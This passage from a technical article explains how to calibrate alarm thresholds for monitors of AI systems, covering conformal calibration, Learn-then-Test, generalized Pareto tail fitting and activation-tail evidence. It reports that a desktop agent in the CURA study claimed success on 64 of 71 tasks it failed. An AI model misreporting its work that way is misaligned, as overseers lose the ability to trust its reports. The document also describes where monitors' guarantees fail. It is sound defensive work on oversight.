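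For false alarms, their average rule accepts a threshold if (k + 1)/(m + 1) is at most the target, where k is the number of false alarms among the m safe calibration sequences. This is the same as conformal calibration. Their high-confidence rule accepts a threshold if an upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is at most the target. They calculated that limit with a general-purpose bound, which also works for errors that aren't yes-or-no counts, but for false alarms the binomial calculation above is exact.

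Schirmer and colleagues tested both rules on step-by-step mathematics solutions and on two datasets of harmful conversations. The scores came from separate verifier models that read the text, so these were not activation monitors. Both rules met their guarantees on held-out test sequences over ten runs. A more complex method, which fits a separate statistical model for every step, exceeded its targets of 5% and 10% on one of the mathematics models. The simple thresholds also tended to raise correct alarms earlier, about halfway through an incorrect solution. Recall depended mostly on the verifier. It was close to 100% on the dataset whose verifier had been trained for that exact task, and below 80% on the other.

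Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, calibrated an alarm for an AI agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 test tasks and claimed success on 64 of the 71 it failed, so its own reports were of little use for finding failures. The monitor uses signals visible from outside, such as the length of the agent's output, phrases like "not working" in its written reasoning, and unexpected changes on the screen. It has no access to activations. It adds the signals up in a running total that cannot fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. An alarm counts as false here if the agent goes on to solve the task.

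Kumar and colleagues chose the threshold with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. It starts from a very high threshold and uses a binomial test to check whether the false-alarm rate is convincingly below the target. It repeats the test at slightly lower thresholds until one fails, then keeps the last one that passed. On a fine enough grid of thresholds, this gives the same threshold as the ranking rule.

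The false-alarm rates they report most prominently come from the same successful tasks they used to choose the thresholds. In a better check, they randomly split the 290 successes into three parts, for fitting the monitor, choosing the threshold and testing it, and repeated this 200 times.

| Target | False alarms, calibration tasks | False alarms, held-out tasks | Failures detected, held-out check | Splits above the target |
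|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 24% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 5.6% | 41% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 14.0% | 56% | 6.5% |

The held-out rates support the method, but the last column is only a rough check on the 5% failure chance, because the 200 splits reuse the same 290 tasks and each test set is small. The targets had to be modest, because certifying a 1% rate requires 299 successes for calibration and only 290 were available in total.

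*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies the same methods to a probe on the internal states of models that control robots. Its main results use a threshold set by conformal calibration on the highest score in each successful run. An alternative uses Learn-then-Test to limit both false alarms and late or missed detections, and sets no threshold if none satisfies both limits.

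### What the guarantees assume

All of these methods assume that the calibration units and the units in use come from the same distribution. The average guarantee requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration units and the new unit is equally likely. The high-confidence guarantee also requires independence.

Dependence between conversations can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose the 10,000 conversations in the earlier example are 1,000 groups of ten near-identical ones, perhaps from automated jobs. The ten highest scores then all come from one group, so the fifth-highest score is in effect the highest of 1,000 independent scores. The chance that the true rate exceeds 0.1% rises from 2.9% to 37%. Keeping one conversation per group would restore the guarantee, but only at the strength that a sample of 1,000 allows.

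A change in the traffic is harder to correct. Kumar and colleagues found that the false-alarm rate tripled at the same threshold when a stronger model did the agent's planning, and one of Gao's thresholds, certified for 10%, produced 18.7% on test data. For the conformal method, Bista and colleagues show that if the calibration and deployment distributions differ by ε in total variation, the false-alarm rate is at most p + ε. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. An ε of 0.1% is negligible for a 5% target, but for a 0.001% target it allows a false-alarm rate about a hundred times the target. This could happen if one conversation in a thousand were of a new, harmless kind that always set off the probe.

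### Rates below 3/m

Even when the assumptions hold, you cannot certify a false-alarm rate much below 3/m at 95% confidence by ranking scores from m benign conversations. With 10,000 conversations, the limit is 0.03%, or 300 false alarms per million. The average false-alarm rate can be guaranteed down to about 1/m, and conformal methods cannot guarantee a lower rate unless they add a model of the tail.

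Raising the threshold above the highest benign score in the sample doesn't lower the upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If that score is a logit of 9, thresholds of 9 and 14 both get the same limit of 0.03%, because the limit depends on the order of the scores and not on the distances between them. But a benign score of 14 seems much less likely if the top few hundred benign scores thin out steadily from 6 to 9 than if they are scattered with wide gaps. Using those distances requires an assumption about how the tail continues.

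## Fitting a generalized Pareto tail and reading off a threshold

Dekkers and de Haan (1989), in *On the Estimation of the Extreme-Value Index and Large Quantile Estimation*, point out that a sample of n observations isn't enough to estimate a level exceeded less often than 1 time in n without an extra condition on the distribution. Their example was the Dutch sea dikes. After the flood of 1953, the government wanted dikes that the sea would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of topping in a given year, but tide records cover far less than 10,000 years. Dekkers and de Haan used the gaps between the high values they had to estimate the gaps further up, where they had no data.

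### The theorem

The extra condition comes from the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem of the mid-1970s. For most distributions, the excesses over a high level u nearly follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare this to the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values nearly follow a normal curve, whatever the distribution of the values.

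In symbols, let S be the score of a random benign unit, and let s* be the highest value it can take, which may be infinite. The distribution of the excesses over u is

F_u(x) = P(S − u ≤ x | S > u).

The GPD has a scale σ > 0 and a shape ξ:

H(x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ) if ξ ≠ 0, and H(x) = 1 − exp(−x/σ) if ξ = 0.

Here x is positive and, when ξ is negative, at most −σ/ξ. The symbol σ denotes a scale parameter, not the sigmoid function. The theorem is that, for some fixed ξ and a suitable scale σ(u) at each level u, the largest difference between F_u and H over all x goes to zero as u approaches s*.

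The theorem holds if and only if the block maxima of independent scores converge to a GEV distribution, which then has the same ξ (Drees, Ferreira and de Haan, 2004, *On Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Extreme Value Index*). Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, says that all common continuous distributions satisfy this condition. Dekkers and de Haan work through the normal, gamma, Cauchy, logistic, exponential and uniform distributions, among others.

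The generalized Pareto approximation fails for some distributions, such as those with a tail so heavy that the chance of exceeding x falls only like 1/ln x. It can also fail for scores that take only whole-number values. de Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, proved that when the limit is exponential, the share of the remaining probability on any single value must shrink toward zero as the values grow. The number of coin tosses until the first head violates this condition, because the next number always holds half of the remaining probability. A monitor that counts flagged sentences could have the same problem, but a probe's logits are close enough to continuous for this not to matter.

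### What the shape parameter means

De Haan explained excesses with a light bulb. If a bulb has already burned for u hours, the excess is the time it has left. The three cases of ξ differ in how the time left changes as u grows.

When ξ is negative, the wait has an upper limit, so the longer you have waited, the less time you have left on average. If a bus comes exactly every ten minutes and you arrive at random, your wait is uniform between 0 and 10 minutes, which is a GPD with ξ = −1. After four minutes, you have at most six left to wait.

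When ξ is zero, the generalized Pareto distribution is the exponential distribution, and the time left does not depend on the time already passed. The wait for the next call at a quiet switchboard is roughly like this.

A positive ξ means the excesses over a threshold get larger as the threshold rises. Large fortunes, for example, roughly follow a Pareto distribution, so people with more than 10 million typically exceed 10 million by about ten times as much as people with more than 1 million exceed 1 million.

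All three cases follow from one property of the GPD. If the excesses over u follow a GPD exactly, the excesses over any higher level v also follow a GPD, with the same ξ and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). When ξ is below 1, the average excess over v is this scale divided by 1 − ξ.

The difference between the cases is modest near u and enormous further out:

| Shape ξ | Share of excesses above 3σ | Share of excesses above 10σ |
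|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.4% | none (the limit is 4σ) |
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.0045% |
| 0.25 | 10.7% | 0.67% |

Notation for the shape parameter ξ varies between authors. Engelke and colleagues write γ for ξ, which changes only the symbol, but Chen, Ye and Zhao (2017) use k = −ξ, so their heavy tails have a negative shape parameter. An operator who copies a fitted value from one convention into a formula from the other will treat a heavy tail as bounded.

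### Why the limit matters

The theorem describes the limit as u approaches the top of the distribution. An operator has to work at one finite u, where the GPD is only an approximation, and the theorem does not establish how accurate that approximation is.

For normally distributed scores, the generalized Pareto approximation improves very slowly as the threshold rises. The shape parameter ξ approaches 0 in the limit, but Belzile and Davison (2026) note in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that it is negative for all practical purposes. Their formula for the effective shape at a given height gives about −0.15 at the 98th percentile and −0.05 at the level that 1 in 100,000 values exceed. A shape fitted near the 98th percentile would therefore be too negative at higher levels.

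The theorem also limits only the absolute difference between the two curves, but an operator needs a small relative error at a very small probability. Suppose the fitted curve is within 0.001 of the true one everywhere, which would look like an excellent fit. If the target allows only 1 in 2,000 of the exceedances (0.0005) to raise an alarm, the true share could be as high as 0.0015, three times the target. The operator is therefore assuming that the GPD's relative error is also small far up the tail, which the theorem does not guarantee at any particular u.

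### From the fit to a threshold

Suppose that k of the n benign units score above the fitting threshold u, so their share of the sample is ζ = k/n. The operator fits σ and ξ to the excesses of those k units, then looks for the score t at which the estimated false-alarm rate equals the target p. A benign unit scores above t only if it first scores above u. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

P(S > t) ≈ ζ·(1 + ξ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

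Setting this equal to p and solving for t gives

t = u + (σ/ξ)·[(p/ζ)^(−ξ) − 1],

or, when ξ = 0,

t = u + σ·ln(ζ/p).

The formula applies to targets below ζ. A target above ζ would put the alarm threshold below u, where there are enough benign scores to set it without a tail model.

### Fitting σ and ξ

The usual way to fit the two parameters is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed excesses x₁, …, x_k most probable. The quantity to maximise is

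ℓ(σ, ξ) = −k·ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ)·Σ ln(1 + ξxᵢ/σ).

When ξ is fixed at zero, the best σ is the average excess. Otherwise, fitting ξ and σ takes a numerical search. *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory* (2023), which applies these methods to a measure of how much individual weights contribute to a network's errors, warns that the results can be numerically unstable. The standard substitution θ = ξ/σ makes the search easier. For any given θ, the best ξ is the average of ln(1 + θxᵢ), and σ is then ξ/θ, so the search is only over θ.

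Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, doesn't change the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ. This suits probes, because their bias and overall scale depend largely on arbitrary details of training.

Maximum likelihood fitting fails when the tail ends too abruptly at an upper limit. If ξ is below −1, the likelihood can grow without bound as the fitted limit approaches the highest observed score, so there is no best fit. If ξ is between −1 and −1/2, a fit may exist, but the usual standard errors do not apply. An operator can run into these problems by fitting sigmoid outputs instead of logits. For example, if the logits have an exponential tail with scale 0.8, the sigmoid outputs have a tail with ξ = −0.8.

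For ξ above −1/2 and a large number of exceedances, the estimate of ξ is approximately normal with standard error

(1 + ξ)/√k.

When ξ is near zero, its standard error is 0.10 with 100 exceedances and 0.032 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many exceedances. The total number of conversations doesn't affect the error, so 1,000 exceedances determine ξ equally well whether they come from 5,000 conversations or 50,000.

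The estimates of σ and ξ are also negatively correlated, at about −0.7 when ξ is zero and u is fixed in advance. A sample that makes ξ too high tends to make σ too low, so the two errors partly cancel in the threshold. Treating the estimates as independent therefore overstates the threshold's uncertainty.

The standard error measures only sampling variation, and it assumes that the units are independent and that the excesses follow the GPD closely enough. Drees and colleagues show that when the excesses do not, the estimate is also biased, by an amount that depends on how fast the tail approaches its limiting shape. Lowering u to get more exceedances reduces the standard error but usually increases this bias, so the choice of u needs separate checks.

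### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator has 50,000 independent benign conversations and wants a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The 98th percentile of the scores is a logit of 3.0, so the operator takes u = 3.0, which leaves 1,000 exceedances and ζ = 0.02. The fit gives σ = 0.8 and ξ = 0. Then

t = 3.0 + 0.8 × ln(0.02/0.00001) = 3.0 + 0.8 × ln 2,000 = 3.0 + 6.08 = 9.08.

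A real estimate of ξ would almost never be exactly zero, but this makes no difference if the estimate is close enough to zero. With ξ = 0.001, the general formula gives 9.10.

The same fit gives a threshold for any other target below 2%:

| Target false-alarm rate | Alarm threshold | Expected number of the 50,000 above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.40 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 7.24 | 5 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 9.08 | 0.5 |
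| 0.0001% | 10.92 | 0.05 |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms raises the threshold by 0.8 × ln 10, or 1.84 logits. The operator can check the first two rows against the data by counting how many conversations score above 5.40 and 7.24. The last two rows depend almost entirely on the assumption that the exponential pattern continues.

The operator could certify a rate no lower than about 6 in 100,000 at 95% confidence using the observed scores alone. An order-statistic threshold would also vary widely from sample to sample. If the fitted tail is right, the highest of the 50,000 benign scores would fall between about 7.6 and 10.9 in 90% of samples. The fitted threshold varies less because it uses all 1,000 exceedances.

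However, 9.08 is a best estimate and has no such guarantee. Even if the GPD is exactly right, sampling error could put the true rate above 1 in 100,000. The standard error of ξ in this example is 0.032, and small errors in ξ matter more the further the threshold lies beyond the data.

### Other estimators

Hydrologists often use probability-weighted moments instead of maximum likelihood. The method needs two averages. The first, a₀, is the mean excess. The second, a₁, is a mean in which each excess is weighted by the share of excesses larger than it. For a GPD with ξ below 1, the parameters follow directly:

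ξ = 2 − a₀/(a₀ − 2a₁), and σ = 2a₀a₁/(a₀ − 2a₁).

The method doesn't require a search, so it cannot fail to converge, and Belzile and Davison note that it works well in small samples. It fails for very heavy tails, because the mean excess is infinite when ξ is 1 or more and the equations have no meaning. The usual standard errors already stop applying at ξ = 1/2, according to the documentation of NAG's *G07BFF*, a routine for fitting the GPD. When the tail is bounded, the fitted upper limit can fall below an observed score.

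The Hill estimator is simpler still. It is the average of ln(Sᵢ/u) over the k scores above u. When ξ is positive, its standard error is ξ/√k, which at ξ = 0.2 is one sixth of the maximum likelihood standard error. But the estimate is positive even when ξ is not, and adding a constant to the scores changes it.

Both faults would be serious for a probe. In the worked example the true shape is zero, but the Hill estimator would give about 0.22. Its usual quantile formula, t = u·(ζ/p)^ξ, would then put the threshold near 15.7 instead of 9.08. If the operator first added 10 to every logit, which changes nothing about the monitor, the same method would give a threshold equivalent to about 10.2 on the original scale.

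Belzile and Davison saw a similar effect in summer rainfall at Padua from 1878 to 2016. As they included more exceedances, the Hill-based estimate of the once-in-a-century rainfall rose steadily, while maximum likelihood and a close relative of probability-weighted moments gave nearly identical estimates that barely changed. For logits, where the sign of ξ is unknown and zero is an arbitrary point, maximum likelihood is the safer default, with probability-weighted moments as a cross-check.

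### OpenMax

Researchers applied extreme value models to neural network activations well before anyone put probes on chatbots. They wanted image classifiers to detect pictures of unfamiliar objects. A classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object assigns one of those labels to every picture, even if it shows something else.

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) proposed OpenMax, a replacement for a network's final step. They took the activations of the last layer before the output probabilities in AlexNet, an image classifier. For each class, they averaged these activations over the training images that the network classified correctly and measured each image's distance from the average. They then fitted a Weibull distribution, an extreme value model for bounded quantities, to the 20 largest distances.

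OpenMax uses the Weibull curve to convert a new image's distance from a class average into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class. It uses these probabilities to reduce the activations of the ten highest-scoring classes, and adds the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if no class is probable enough.

OpenMax correctly handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 test images than the ordinary network did with the best possible cut-off on its output probabilities. The test set included 30,000 unfamiliar or deliberately deceptive images. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) later got better results by modelling the class activations directly, without using averages or distances.

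Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits "open space risk", meaning that it cannot accept images as familiar when their activations are arbitrarily far from those of the training images. But the proof only requires the outlier probability to rise with distance. It would hold even if the curve fit badly, so it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate. They chose the number 20 because it gave the best classification results, and they avoided a fixed threshold on the outlier probability because they considered it hard to calibrate. OpenMax is therefore a precedent for fitting tails to activations, but not for setting an alarm threshold at a stated false-alarm rate.

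### SPADE

SPADE, introduced in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025), comes closer. It is designed to make an image classifier abstain on pictures unlike its training data (out of distribution, or OOD) and on pictures that an attacker has subtly altered. For each training image, SPADE scales the activations of the network's second-to-last layer to length 1 and computes a score, the distance to the image's k-th nearest neighbour in the same class. It then fits a GPD by maximum likelihood to each class's distances above a fitting threshold. Atienza and colleagues also considered fitting block maxima, but the results depended too much on the number and size of the blocks.

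SPADE measures a new image's distance to the training images of the predicted class. It abstains if the distance is above the level that the fitted model gives for a chosen small probability τ. This resembles the procedure for a probe, but the rule has no counterpart to ζ, the share of ordinary images above the fitting threshold, so τ is not the share of ordinary images on which SPADE will abstain. SPADE's distances also come from the classifier's own training images, which may lie closer together than new ones do.

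The main theorem concerns attacks. Suppose an attacker starts with a training image of class A and changes it by an amount ε so that the network labels it B. Let R be the distance at which SPADE abstains for class B, and let D be a distance that images of A and B exceed with probability 1 − τ. The theorem assumes that the network is K-Lipschitz up to this layer, meaning that changing an image by ε moves its activations by at most Kε. Then, with probability at least 1 − τ, either SPADE abstains or

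ε ≥ (D − R)/K.

If SPADE does not abstain, the altered image is within R of a training image of class B. The original is within Kε of the altered image, so it is within Kε + R of that training image. But images of the two classes are probably at least D apart, so Kε + R must be at least D.

An attack must therefore exceed a minimum size to get past SPADE, if the fitted tails are accurate, the classes are well separated (D greater than R) and K is not too large. For big networks, K can be so large that the bound is useless. A second theorem replaces K with a local value that only has to hold near the given image. On one network the local values were around 14 to 16, and the resulting bound on ε for a representative image was less than 0.002. A third theorem gives a similar result for unfamiliar images that an attacker alters to look familiar. None of the theorems limits how often SPADE abstains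 on ordinary images.

In the experiments, the tail model helped mainly by needing less data. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, SPADE usually did slightly worse than a method that puts a threshold directly on the nearest-neighbour distance. Atienza and colleagues suggest this is because each class's tail is fitted to so few data points. But when they discarded most of the training images in a smaller collection, SPADE's performance stayed stable while the simpler method's fell considerably.

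The false-alarm rates in these experiments were far too high for an activation monitor. In the ImageNet tests, SPADE rejected between 25% and 85% of ordinary images at the thresholds that caught 95% of unfamiliar ones, depending on the kind of unfamiliar image.

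## What is known about the tails of language-model activations

The worked example used ξ = 0 for convenience. The tail of a real probe's scores may have a different shape, and the threshold depends heavily on it. With the same u, ζ and σ, a shape of 0.13 would raise the threshold for 1 false alarm in 100,000 from 9.08 to 13.3, and a shape of 0.34 would raise it to 31. Engineers have published many measurements of extreme activations, mostly because a few huge values make it hard to run a model in low-precision arithmetic. Nearly all of these measurements are of single activations, but an alarm depends on a combination of thousands.

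Four quantities are easy to confuse here, and each can have its own tail:

- A coordinate is one number in the list of activations h.
- A projection is the weighted sum w·h, which is a linear probe's score for one token, apart from the bias.
- A sparse-autoencoder feature is a projection onto a direction that a second network has learned without labels, set to zero unless it is large enough.
- A conversation maximum is the highest value that any of these reaches over all the tokens of a conversation.

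### Massive activations

Sometimes a coordinate is thousands of times larger than its neighbours. For *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and examined the roughly 40,000 activations at one middle layer. The median magnitude was 0.2 and 99% of the values were below about 1.1, but the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. They defined massive activations as values above 100 that are also at least about 1,000 times the median.

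The massive activations form a separate cluster rather than the end of a heavy tail, because the model uses them as constants. A Pareto curve through the 99th percentile and the maximum has ξ ≈ 1.3 and predicts that the largest value in 100 such texts would be about a million. But the largest value hardly changes from one text to the next, and over 100 sequences it averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. The massive activations always occur in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages, the model worked as well as before. Setting them to zero reduced its average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Because the massive values are a separate cluster, a GPD fitted to them and the ordinary values together would describe neither group.

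*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the constants to one or two early blocks. The middle layers pass them on, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, the 14th of 72 blocks adds them and the 70th and 72nd remove them. Probes often read the middle layers, where the constants are present.

Newer models vary much more. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 open models on the same 5,000 texts (about 19.5 million tokens). Twenty of the models had massive activations by the 2024 definition. The table gives the magnitudes for five of the 24 models, each at one layer.

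| Model | Largest | 10th largest | 100th largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 696,320 | 696,320 | 667,648 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43,008 | 42,496 | 42,240 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 17,664 | 16,896 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,656 | 808 | 294 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 848 | 87.5 |

In the first three models, the hundred largest values lie within 5% of each other, which again suggests a cluster. The values for Gemma-2-9B thin out gradually, as they would in a tail. Chen and colleagues also repeated the measurement for four models on random subsets of 1,000 texts. The standard deviation of the maximum across subsets was at most about 10% of its average. A Pareto tail with ξ = 0.34 would give roughly 30%, even allowing for the overlap between subsets.

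All the values in the first three rows are numbers that bfloat16, a 16-bit format, can represent, which explains why so many are exactly equal. The format can represent only multiples of 4,096 near 700,000, and only multiples of 1/16 between 8 and 16, where the worked example's alarm threshold lies. A probe that computes its final score in bfloat16 will produce many tied scores in its tail, so it is better to compute that score in 32-bit arithmetic.

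### Curves fitted to ordinary coordinates

The most detailed published fits use Student's t-distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails. Its degrees of freedom, ν, control how heavy the tails are. For large x, the probability of exceeding x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−ν), so the shape parameter ξ is 1/ν. In *Learning from Students*, Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted this distribution to the activations of 12 language models, among other networks, and averaged ν over each network's layers. The last column below shows what the worked example's threshold would become if a probe's scores had the same ξ.

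| Model | Average ν | ξ = 1/ν | Threshold for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 7.81 | 0.13 | 13.3 |
| OPT-1B | 5.91 | 0.17 | 15.4 |
| BLOOM-7B | 4.51 | 0.22 | 18.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2.98 | 0.34 | 31.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.60 | 128 |

An operator should not use these values of ξ, partly because the fits describe the whole distribution, so its middle determines ν. Dotzel and colleagues judged the fit by the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves. By this measure, the t-distribution fit better than the normal distribution in all 12 language models. But beyond the 99.9th percentile, two cumulative curves cannot differ by more than 0.001, so the tail barely affects the measure.

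Second, fitting one curve to a whole layer mixes thousands of coordinates that have different averages and spreads. A t-distribution is a mixture of normal distributions whose spreads vary randomly, so every coordinate could be normal across texts, with ξ = 0, while the pooled values follow a t-distribution with ν = 3.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, found something close to this in Qwen3-0.6B. They took the largest 0.1% of activations in a deep layer and calculated how much of each value came from its coordinate's average over all tokens. Early in training the averages contributed almost nothing. Late in training they accounted for about 95% of the squared value in the median case. Once the team subtracted each coordinate's average, what remained was much closer to a normal distribution. For a coordinate with average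 m and standard deviation τ, their model of the tail is

P(|Y| > x) = Q((x − |m|)/τ) + Q((x + |m|)/τ),

where Q is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution. If m is 10 and τ is 1, a value of 12 is enormous compared with typical activations near zero, but it is only two standard deviations above that coordinate's own average.

In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) plotted activations of Llama-3-8B on web text. The activations entering the attention and feed-forward blocks looked roughly normal, and those inside the blocks looked like a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. The normal and Laplace distributions both have ξ = 0 in the limit. The team compared the curves by eye, didn't fit the tails separately, and noted that some activations had outliers.

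Other researchers report kurtosis, a measure of tail heaviness that equals 3 for a normal distribution. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 in GPT-2-style models by changing the optimiser and the attention formula, with no loss of performance. But they calculated it across the coordinates of one token, not across texts. In their simplified model, a token has one large constant coordinate and D − 1 normal ones. This gives a kurtosis of roughly D, or about 4,000 for a typical 7-billion-parameter model, even though no coordinate has a heavy tail across texts.

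Large outliers depend on how developers build and train a model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, in which replacing the optimiser prevented the usual outliers. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that sparse gates inside the attention mechanism may also reduce them. In Chen and colleagues' measurements of released models, the largest activation is 35,328 in Qwen3-32B but 1,512 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a similar-sized model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Measurements on one model are therefore a poor guide to another, even in the same family.

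### From coordinates to a probe's score

Much of this evidence has no bearing on a probe, because constants can't make a score's tail heavier. Write μ for the average activations. The score is then

w·h + b = (w·μ + b) + w·(h − μ).

The first bracket is the same for every token, so it shifts all scores equally and leaves ξ unchanged. Only the second term varies. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports massive activations at every token in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models. The same reasoning applies to these activations as long as their values stay nearly constant.

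The heavy tails of single coordinates also depend partly on the choice of axes. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the activations of language models, which spreads the outliers over many coordinates without changing the models' output. Rotating a probe's weights in the same way leaves its score w·h unchanged, so the scores have the same tail whether or not single coordinates have huge outliers.

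What remains is the variation of the whole sum. A projection adds up thousands of terms, and if many weak, loosely related terms contribute, the middle of the distribution looks normal. The far tail can be quite different. Suppose one coordinate X has a heavy upper tail and a positive weight w₁, and the sum R of all the other terms has a lighter tail. Then for large enough t,

P(w₁X + R > t) ≈ P(w₁X > t).

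The heaviest term dominates eventually, however small its weight, and the score has the same ξ as that term.

For example, let R be standard normal, let X follow a t-distribution with ν = 3, and let w₁ be 0.1. At a score of 2, near the 98th percentile, the heavy term increases the share of units above by less than a tenth. At a score of 5, it multiplies the share by about forty, from 3 in 10 million to roughly 120 in 10 million. If an operator fits the tail to 1,000 scores above 2, an average of only about 0.5 of them will be above 5, so the fit will almost certainly miss the heavy tail.

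Some evidence on projections comes from random directions. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied 454 model-layer combinations across language, vision, protein and genomic models. If projections are normally distributed, the largest of 100,000 lies about 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. In some layers, the activations had heavier tails than a normal distribution and the largest projections were well above 4.26, so summing many terms does not always remove heavy tails.

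There is reason to expect a heavier tail along a trained probe's direction than along a random one. Training picks a direction along which texts about a particular subject, such as explosives or medical emergencies, score high. Most benign texts have nothing to do with the subject and score low, while the few that mention it harmlessly score much higher. The upper tail of benign scores may then consist mostly of these few texts, whose scores can follow a different distribution from the rest.

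### What normalisation changes

Most current language models rescale the activations before each block. The usual method, RMS normalisation, is

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h/‖h‖,

where d is the number of coordinates and ‖h‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. Every normalised vector has length √d. (In practice it is very slightly shorter, because software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If a probe reads normalised activations, the projection is largest when the vector points in exactly the same direction as w, so

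w·h ≤ ‖w‖√d.

A score with an upper limit cannot have a positive ξ, however heavy the tails of the original coordinates are. This seems to rule out the heavy tails in the table above.

The limit may be too far away to matter, though. If the activation vector pointed in a random direction, the score would have a standard deviation of about ‖w‖, and the limit would be √d standard deviations above the average, or about 90 for the 8,192 coordinates of Llama-3.3-70B. The limiting value of ξ would be −2/(d − 1), or about −0.0002, which is too close to zero to detect in any realistic sample. A tail can also follow a Pareto curve with positive ξ for dozens of standard deviations before it bends down towards the limit. With weights of length 1 and no bias, the thresholds of 13 and 31 in the table would be well below the limit of 90. An operator therefore can't assume that ξ is negative at the alarm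 threshold just because the activations are normalised.

Real models also multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned number, called a gain. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* leaves the gains out of the formula because they can be folded into the weights that follow. Folding them into a probe's weights replaces each weight wⱼ with wⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the gain, and the limit becomes √d times the length of the new weight vector. The limit remains finite, but a few coordinates may count for much more than others. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, found that the gains add outliers in particular coordinates.

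This limit does not apply to the many probes that read activations before normalisation. The length of these activation vectors varies from token to token, and a longer vector scales up every projection. Even if the scores were normally distributed at each length, mixing lengths would give a heavier tail than a normal distribution has. An operator can remove this source of variation by normalising the activations before training the probe.

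Normalisation has a different effect on the few tokens that carry massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, two of the activation vector's 4,096 coordinates have massive values, about 2,557 and −1,507, which make up nearly all of its length. Normalisation reduces them to about 55 and −32 and shrinks the other coordinates almost to zero. The probe's score at such a token is then roughly 55 times one weight minus 32 times another, plus the bias, whatever the text is about.

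A conversation's maximum score is at least as high as the score at its first token. If that first score is high, thousands of harmless conversations could have almost the same maximum, and no tail model would fit those maxima. Leaving the first token out of the maximum solves most of this problem. For models that also store massive activations at punctuation marks, the operator can compare the scores at those tokens with the rest.

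### Sparse-autoencoder features and conversation maxima

A monitor can also use sparse-autoencoder features as scores. The simplest kind of feature has the value

z = max(0, w·(h − c) + a),

where c and a are constants that the autoencoder has learned. Whenever the feature is active, its value is a projection plus a constant. Above zero it therefore has the same tail as a linear probe with the same direction w, and the arguments about projections carry over. The practical difference is that most of its values are exactly zero. A feature that is active on 1 token in 10,000 gives only about 2,000 positive values in 20 million tokens, and the fitting threshold has to lie among them.

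Little published work covers the distribution of feature values. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) informally notes that the distribution of a single feature's values often has several peaks, especially in early layers. A peak above the fitting threshold would be a problem for extrapolation. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits a power law to the average squared values of different features, ranked from strongest to weakest. This describes how strength varies between features, not how often one feature reaches an extreme value. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark made of artificial data, assumes that the strength of an active feature follows a normal distribution cut off at zero.

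Conversations usually differ from each other statistically. A harmless conversation about chemistry may score high at hundreds of tokens, while one about cooking has no high scores. If all conversations were statistically similar, the conversation maximum should have the same ξ as the token scores. When they differ, the tail of the maxima also depends on how many high-scoring conversations there are and how much those differ from each other, which token-level fits do not measure. Even a precise estimate of ξ for token scores would therefore be weak evidence about the conversation maximum, which is the quantity most operators set their threshold on.

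### Reward models

Some indirect evidence comes from reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model is a language model with a final layer that turns its activations into a numerical rating of the whole text. It resembles a probe that gives each conversation one score, except that training adjusts the entire network, not just the final layer.

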